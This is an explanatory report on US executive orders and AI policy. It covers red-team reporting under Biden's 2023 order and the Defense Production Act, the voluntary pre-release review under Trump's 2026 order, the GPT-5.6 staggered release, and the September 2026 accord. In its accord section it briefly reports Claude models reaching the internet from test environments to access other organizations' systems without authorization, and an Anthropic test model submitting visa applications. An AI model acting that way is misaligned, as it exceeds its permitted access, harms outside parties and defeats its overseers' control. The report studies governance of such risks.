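# Executive orders mandating pre-deployment red-teaming, third-party audits and liability for frontier AI models

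## What an executive order can require, and what the three duties mean

An executive order is a written directive from the president of the United States to federal agencies. Presidents have used such orders to set policy on artificial intelligence since 2023, and one proposal is that a president should go further and impose three duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies would have to test a model adversarially before release (red-teaming), let outsiders check their safety claims (third-party audits) and be legally responsible for harm that their models cause (liability). Federal law still leaves red-teaming and audits largely to the companies' choice. No executive order published by early December 2026 imposes all three duties. President Biden's order of October 2023 made companies report the results of red-team tests, and President Trump's order of June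 2026 asks them to submit models voluntarily for government testing.

### The models and the duties

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Anthropic limited the release of one such model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security holes in software, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Since the frontier moves, lawmakers look for a fixed threshold, and they have often set it at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued by President Biden, also defines a category of models by the danger they pose. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well at tasks posing a serious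 risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

The same order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, usually by people who adopt an attacker's methods. A tester might pose as a chemistry student and try, over dozens of messages, to coax a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. "Pre-deployment" red-teaming happens before anyone outside the company can use the model, though the company's own staff may have been using it for months.

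In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. For example, if a developer has promised to release no model until its biological-weapons tests are complete, an auditor would read the test logs, interview the staff who ran the tests and compare the test dates with the release date. The auditor might never prompt the model, because the audit examines the company's conduct.

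Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying compensation. If criminals used a model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. It would have to show, among other things, that the developer fell short of the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonable company in its position would have taken. A developer pays for testing and audits on every model, but liability costs it nothing until something goes wrong. The prospect of a lawsuit may still change what it does beforehand.

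### Orders to agencies and orders to companies

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. But Kevin Richards, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *Executive Orders* (2021) that presidents have issued them since George Washington and that their authority to do so is widely accepted. The White House budget office normally circulates a draft among the agencies concerned, and Justice Department lawyers then review its legality. Presidents have skipped these steps for important orders without legal consequence.

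The president heads the executive branch, so an order that only tells agencies how to do their work raises few difficulties. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported that on September 29, 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing wherever the law allows. Agencies have to comply with that order, but a software company can still call its product AI.

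Much of Biden's 2023 order also worked this way. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models. The Secretary had to produce the guidelines, but developers had no legal duty to follow them.

An order needs a further source of power to bind developers. Richards writes that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the president's own constitutional powers or from a delegation by Congress. Orders that rest on the Constitution alone mostly concern the military or foreign relations. For example, Truman relied on his position as commander in chief to desegregate the armed forces. Domestic orders usually rely on authority granted by a statute.

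Several statutes might provide some authority. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal research institute's survey written while Biden's order was still in force, ranks them by likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, comes first, followed by export controls. Emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law are also among the more promising. LawAI nonetheless concludes that a comprehensive licensing regime for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Each of these laws was written for another purpose and would support only some of the requirements an order might impose.

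### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on presidents acting without a statute arose from a labor dispute in the steel industry during the Korean War. In late 1951, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. Federal mediation also failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was to begin, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued him.

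The Supreme Court struck down Truman's order less than eight weeks after he signed it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and found that neither authorized the order. Two statutes did allow the government to take private property, but the administration admitted that it had not met their conditions. It had considered one of them, part of the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Black also objected to the order's form because, like a statute, it gave reasons for a policy, set rules of conduct and authorized an official to make more rules. An executive order that set up a testing regime for AI developers without a statute behind it would take much the same form.

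Black's opinion allows little variation in the degree of presidential power. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately that presidential power varies with the position Congress has taken. Courts have since mostly used his account, which sorts the situations into three categories.

In the first category, the president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is greatest here because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden. The steel seizure fell outside this category because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

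The second category covers cases in which Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority and the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on abstract theory. Long practice can help the president here. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's withdrawal of public land from private claims, partly because Congress had accepted at least 252 similar orders without objection. Presidents have no comparable record of ordering private companies to test software before they sell it. Truman could not use this category either, because Congress had already legislated on how and when the government might seize property.

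That left him in the third category, where a president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress and has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress holds over the subject. Congress had provided other procedures for seizure and for labor disputes, and in 1947 it had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures of this kind. Jackson could have upheld the order only by finding that Congress had no power over strike-bound industries. In 2018 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to strike down Trump's order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress controls spending and had not authorized him to add that condition.

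Jackson called the grouping somewhat oversimplified, and the Supreme Court later described the categories as points along a spectrum, but they can still be used to sort AI orders roughly. If a statute lets the president collect test results, there is a good argument that an order demanding them falls in the first category. An order requiring models to pass a safety test before release, without statutory authority, would belong at best in the second, and its opponents would argue for the third.

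### From a signature to a duty

If a president wanted every frontier developer to hand over its red-team results 30 days before releasing a model, the order would tell an official, probably the Secretary of Commerce, to put this requirement in place by a certain date. The Secretary's lawyers would then look for a statute that lets the department demand the information, and the department would use it by adopting a regulation or writing to the companies directly. Only then would a developer be legally required to submit a particular report on a particular date. If it refused, it would face whatever penalty Congress attached to that statute. A president cannot create a new crime or fine by executive order, so even a broad duty will be weakly enforced if the statute behind it carries a weak penalty.

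The developer can go to court, where it will normally sue the agency. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act and how courts review them, does not allow direct review of the president's actions. It does allow review of agency actions that carry out an order, Richards notes, and judges can also forbid officials to enforce an unlawful directive. The steel companies likewise sued Sawyer rather than Truman.

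Where a statute does delegate power to the president, much of the argument in court is about its wording. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries under an immigration law that lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners "whenever" he finds their entry harmful to the national interest, for as long as he thinks necessary. No statute grants power over frontier models in such broad terms. The Court also tends to give presidents more room on immigration and national security than on purely domestic matters, which is one reason to expect an administration to defend AI testing as a security measure.

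An order would help a person harmed by an AI model less than a developer might fear, because executive orders commonly end with a clause providing that they create no right that anyone can enforce in court. *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked Biden's executive order on AI, contains such a clause.

### How long an order lasts

Trump signed that order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. By his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, it revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. An executive order does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally cancel it at once without anyone's consent, unless Congress has written its contents into a statute. Presidents have repeatedly revoked and revived some orders. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal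 contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush revived it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

Agency actions under an order can take longer to undo than the order itself. Trump told two of his advisers to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. If an agency adopted a regulation through the full public procedure, it generally has to go through that procedure again to repeal it. A duty written into such a regulation is therefore somewhat harder to remove than the order that prompted it, though a new administration can decline to enforce it in the meantime.

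### The voluntary starting point

Two documents from 2023 set out much of what a mandatory order would require. In July, the Biden White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models red-teamed before release by people inside and outside the company, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The commitments carried no penalty for breach.

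The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the risks in context), measure (test and track them) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary, so organizations can adopt all, part or none of it. Such guidance can still have legal consequences later if a statute or contract requires it, or if a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company does.

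The newest pledge goes further on audits but also lacks an enforcement mechanism. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company is to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor to assess them and a board committee to receive the reports, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the text raises the possibility of turning the steps into law over time. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists two target dates that the White House announced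 on December 3, neither of them legally binding: December 31, 2026, for hiring an auditor and January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for internal controls.

### Five questions for each case

The orders, letters, contracts and bills of the years since 2023 differ a great deal in form, and their titles are a poor guide to their force. The same five questions help with all of them:

- What exactly must a company do: run a test, report a result, admit an auditor, delay a release or pay for harm?
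- Which statute or constitutional power supports the demand?
- What happens to a company that refuses?
- Who can challenge the demand in court, and on what grounds?
- How long does the duty last, and who can end it?

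## The 2023 Biden order: compulsory reporting of red-team results

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies, citing the Defense Production Act (DPA) as the authority.

### What companies had to report

The duty fell on any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, so a company could owe a report before it had trained anything. Under the White House text, it had to supply information on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

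- its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and computer security around the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests exposed

The tests were to follow red-teaming guidelines that the order told Commerce to produce through NIST. Until those were ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

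Section 4.2 required companies to disclose their test results. It did not itself require them to run a test, and it set no result that a model had to achieve. A company that had never tested its model for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results. If a test had revealed a dangerous ability, the company had to report the result and describe any measures it had taken, but it could still release the model immediately.

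The order left compulsory testing for later. Another provision gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report to the president on models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That report was to recommend ways of regulating these models, including "requirements for safety evaluations". Section 4.2 gave outside auditors no access and did not make developers liable for harm.

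A separate duty covered large computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which companies train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty could apply to a university or a cloud company that trained no frontier models.

The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015.

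### The thresholds, applied to an invented training run

Commerce could set the technical conditions for reporting and update them. Until it did so, the order supplied its own:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations used in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations used in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data center, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

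Suppose that a company plans to train a general-purpose model on 30,000 chips in one building, and that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of their maximum. Together they perform:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second

The company plans to train for 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. The total is:

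1.2 × 10^19 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

This total is just over the threshold, so the company has to report on the model. If the company stopped training after 96 days, the total would be about 9.95 × 10^25, and it would not have to report.

The cluster threshold is based on what the machines could do at full speed. For 30,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, that is 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the limit. The company would not have to report its cluster until it had about 100,000 such chips. But if it used the same 30,000 chips to train a model on DNA sequences, it would pass the lower biological threshold in about 8,300 seconds, or two hours and 20 minutes.

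A compute threshold lets a company work out in advance whether it is covered. But it is a rough guide to danger, because a developer with better training methods may get the same abilities from less computing. The two models in the example, trained for 96 and 100 days, would be almost identical.

### The power to demand information

The order cited the DPA without saying which part it was using. LawAI concludes from the order's wording and later Commerce statements that it was mainly section 705. That section, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be necessary or appropriate "in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to Commerce.

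Within Commerce, the power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. Its regulations allow it to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, as well as send questionnaires. Section 705 might therefore offer some support to a president who wanted government inspectors to check a developer's safety records, although Biden's order used only the power to demand reports.

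The Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. It had completed more than 60 surveys since 1986, according to one of its earlier notices. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) describes a typical one, in which Commerce and the Pentagon are asking about 500 manufacturing entities what makes it slow and expensive to get 3D-printed parts approved for military use. The bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to LawAI.

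Companies must answer these surveys even if they have a confidentiality agreement with a customer. If a company fails to answer, the bureau can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, so the court order and the possibility of prison matter more. The penalties are for failing to answer, so a company that promptly reported alarming test results would have complied in full.

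The bureau treats the answers as confidential, and an official who willfully discloses them without authorization faces the same maximum penalties. The bureau can release information only if its head decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. The government therefore gets information through Section 705, but the public may learn very little.

### Did continuing reports go too far?

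Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether section 705 could support the AI reports. They argued, among other things, that the DPA concerns production and gives no power to restrict it, and that AI did not present a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments legally dubious. The first is also factually weak, because section 4.2 required reports but did not restrict what companies could build or sell.

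The government would have more difficulty showing that the information helps it enforce or administer the DPA, as the Act requires. A survey of chip factories plainly does, because officials need to know what industry can produce before they place orders or offer loans. It is less obvious how the results of testing an AI model for biological-weapons risks would help. When the Bureau of Industry and Security later proposed a permanent reporting rule, it argued that the information was vital to ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". An opponent could have quoted this as evidence that Commerce was really regulating product safety.

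The government's best answer is the Act's definition of national defense, which Congress has widened over the years to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 invoked both national defense and critical infrastructure, presumably with this definition in mind. If a model can find security holes in the software that runs a power grid, its test results have some bearing on protecting critical infrastructure.

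The duty was also unusual because AI companies had to keep reporting indefinitely, whereas LawAI notes that past surveys covered an industry at one point in time. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to such surveys, saying that using section 705 in peacetime to collect the data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, and Commerce has continued its surveys for decades. That practice would help defend another survey, but it is weaker support for indefinite reporting.

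The wording of section 705 is more helpful to the government here because it allows the president to gather information by regulation, and regulations commonly impose continuing duties. The reporting requirement probably had a sound enough legal basis, though a court could have narrowed it. Nobody had sued when LawAI wrote, and no court appears to have ruled on it before the order was revoked.

An order that made companies run new tests would need a broader reading of the power to "obtain information". Surveys already make companies do some work, such as compiling figures and forecasts, but months of adversarial testing would be a much larger demand, and that phrase is a weak basis for it.

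### From the first demands to the revocation

Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring companies to report "vital information", especially safety test results. The requirement had started by January 29, 2024, around the 90-day deadline. LawAI found no published rule or notice explaining what companies had to file.

Commerce released the public version, a proposed rule, on September 9, 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The rule would have added quarterly AI reporting to the bureau's survey regulations. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists two kinds of filing: quarterly notifications from companies that trained models or acquired clusters above the thresholds, and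 confirmations from covered companies that had nothing new to report. The information would have included security measures for model weights and the results of structured testing, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024).

Some supporters wanted the rule to require more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a "more valid representation" of red-teaming results. It also proposed a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, which would have made the government less dependent on each company's account of its own tests.

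Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's entry, based on a copy collected on November 15, 2024, still lists it as a proposal, and an undated copy of the survey regulations on the bureau's website has no section on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a little over four months after the proposal came out. Compliance with his own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary.

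There seems to be no public account of how many companies filed the 2024 reports, what the tests showed, or whether officials ever acted on a result. Confidentiality may explain part of this. The reports could have given the government early warning of dangerous abilities, but it is also possible that officials never read them.

The revocation removed Biden's instruction to Commerce but left section 705 and the 2012 delegation in place. Commerce could therefore send frontier developers a compulsory questionnaire today without a new executive order.

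### The DPA's stronger powers

Two other parts of the DPA carry stronger powers or more funding. Title I lets the government require companies to accept its contracts and prioritize them. If the Army places a priority order for radios, the manufacturer has to fill it before a commercial customer's order. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million such contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used this power to get masks and ventilators made on the government's schedule.

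Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. LawAI describes two ways to turn this power into a partial licensing system for AI. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order companies that didn't to put other work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and thinks it unlikely.

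When LawAI wrote, nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and recent administrations had used the priority power to increase production. Restricting a model would use the Act for the opposite purpose. The president would also have to find that the material was scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government could not meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might pass this test, but a finished model probably would not, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

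The government is still making rules for using the allocation power. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on December 4, 2026, sets out procedures for allocation orders in the energy sector. But its stated aim is to maximize domestic energy supplies, which is the traditional use of the Act.

Under Title III, the government can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its stock under this title. The government could attach testing or audit conditions to a similar deal with an AI developer, but a developer that did not want the money could ignore them.

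Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. LawAI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to adopt shared safety standards or even to limit how fast their training runs grow.

### Is section 705 still in force?

As of December 5, 2026, section 705 is in force, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress acts. The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, and most of the Act's powers lapsed until November, when Congress revived them until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended them to September 30, 2026.

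The latest extension is one line in H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending law, that replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 705 can expire, unlike a few provisions that are permanent, including section 708 and the Act's protection from damages claims.

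Government funding runs out on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects Congress to pass a large year-end package, a short extension that might last into January or March 2027, or a mix of the two. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the DPA until September 30, 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also limit Title I's priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

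If section 705 lapsed, Commerce could not use it to make new demands. It is less clear whether companies would still have to file reports they already owed. The DPA's expiry clause preserves contracts and other obligations "entered into" before a lapse, but a company ordered to file reports has not really entered into an obligation. A quarterly reporting duty would probably stop until Congress renewed the Act.

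## The June 2026 Trump order: voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Much of the order concerns cyber defense. It directs agencies to strengthen their own systems, help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. Section 3 invites developers to show their most capable new frontier models to the government before release, but does not require them to.

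### How the review works

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to prepare the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

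Unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, the benchmark measures what a model can do. But it is classified, so a developer may not know where its model stands until officials share their assessment, which they may do "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen would not qualify if it was poor at hacking.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting CISA, the president's cyber and science advisers and others. A developer can ask for a decision while still developing the model. The order contains no procedure for appealing the decision.

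If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A May draft, which the administration abandoned, allowed 90 days. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and the release to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and software companies on October 1, for example, the government could start testing it on September 1. The developer could then release the model to the public a week after the partners get it, or three months after.

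The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that defenders can use the model first. A bank, for example, could find and fix security flaws in its own software before criminals had access to the model.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore has no penalty for developers that decline to participate, and it gives officials no power to hold back a model that performs alarmingly well on the benchmark. Unlike Biden's order, it does not rely on the DPA, because a voluntary review does not require that authority.

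The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, including export control law. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this review while officials were still designing the framework. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

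Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The administration reportedly believed that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. The administration's criteria for approving customers are unclear.

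The preview began on June 26. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting access "at their request". Fortune (2026) noted that the company describes its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. In a social media post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called the limit "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone.

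The preview had about 20 partners, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The government had reportedly cleared the launch.

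The process departed from the order in several ways. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Section 3 gives Commerce only a consulting role, yet a Commerce body ran the tests. The order calls for the developer and the government to choose partners together, but Altman described the government approving each customer. Testing also continued while partners were using the model, although the order puts its 30 days of government access before partners use it.

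In June, OpenAI said that "this kind of government access process" should not be the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them (Geo News, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026). The company was also working with the government on a repeatable process for future releases.

A voluntary request from the Trump administration delayed a model release by almost two weeks, although even the compulsory reports under Biden had given the government no power to delay one.

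### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, close to the order's deadline, but declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, also wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) for Lawfare, a publication on national security law. It lists some of what remained unclear in mid-October: which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, for example, because it has its own AI testing institute. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

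Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on public tasks, and some tasks might help attackers. These reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the procedure for choosing partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees with the NSA, and the order classifies only the benchmarking process.

In early October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. Other officials worried that new regulation would slow development or reduce competition.

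### The September accord

The order covers the government's access to a model but not the developer's own safety practices. Trump and six companies addressed those practices in an accord they signed on September 29, known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring is to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, a wider range than the order's cyber benchmark covers.

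The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This promise followed several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

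The accord contains no promise to red-team a model before release or to delay a release after a bad result. The external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a developer with well-run controls could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Amazon and Microsoft made voluntary commitments in 2023 but are not among the six signatories.

Some officials, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead the White House's AI task force, think the accord has more force than its voluntary status suggests. They believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry severe implications under securities law, according to Curi. Their reasoning is presumably that once an auditor has told a board committee about a failing control, the directors cannot claim they didn't know about it. If the company then assures investors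 that its controls work, the investors may be able to sue for fraud. This would matter more once OpenAI and Anthropic went public, and by July both had confidentially filed to do so.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, might also act against a company that advertised independent audits that never took place, because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. But both routes apply to misleading statements, so they would do little about a company that openly withdrew from the accord.

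On December 3, officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. Besides hiring an auditor, the companies agreed to form their internal teams by December 31 and to announce by then how they would put the controls in place. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, Reuters reported. It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed how any company behaves.

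### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. It reports to him and Wiles, but his announcement mentioned no legal authority or oversight duties, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

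The task force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from October 15, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

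Its leaders nonetheless warned companies that week that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents or inadequate corrective action. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Section 705 of the DPA, while it remains in force, might support a compulsory version of this system, but the task force does not appear to have invoked that section.

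Michael has spoken most openly about sanctions. In an October interview, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. As an example, he said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government found out it was jailbroken, and that within two hours it was under export controls.

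Curi counts Michael among the officials wary of new regulation. Michael seems to prefer pressuring individual companies over writing rules for all of them.

### Existing laws instead of new ones

On November 4, Michael promised that the task force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to domestic AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He said the aim was to give Americans confidence in the companies, and warned that "535 legislators" might otherwise write a law that could kill the industry. The task force does not appear to have published the list by December 5.

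The list would have been useful because the administration relies heavily on existing law. Kupor has said that the task force will work with the Justice Department and the FTC, and may also use the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is focused on developing standards for AI companies from existing criminal and civil laws, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. Legal experts have cautioned that this will be difficult because product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. For example, the main federal anti-hacking law generally requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. If a model broke into a company's server during a test that its developer believed was sealed off from the internet, prosecutors would struggle to show that any person intended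 the break-in.

The Justice Department has gone somewhat further with its own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5 and separate from the White House's. The group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and its mandate includes writing guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

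That guidance came out on December 3 and explains how federal prosecutors will assess the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force, highlighted limits on the authority of AI agents, real-time monitoring of their effects and openness to independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026).

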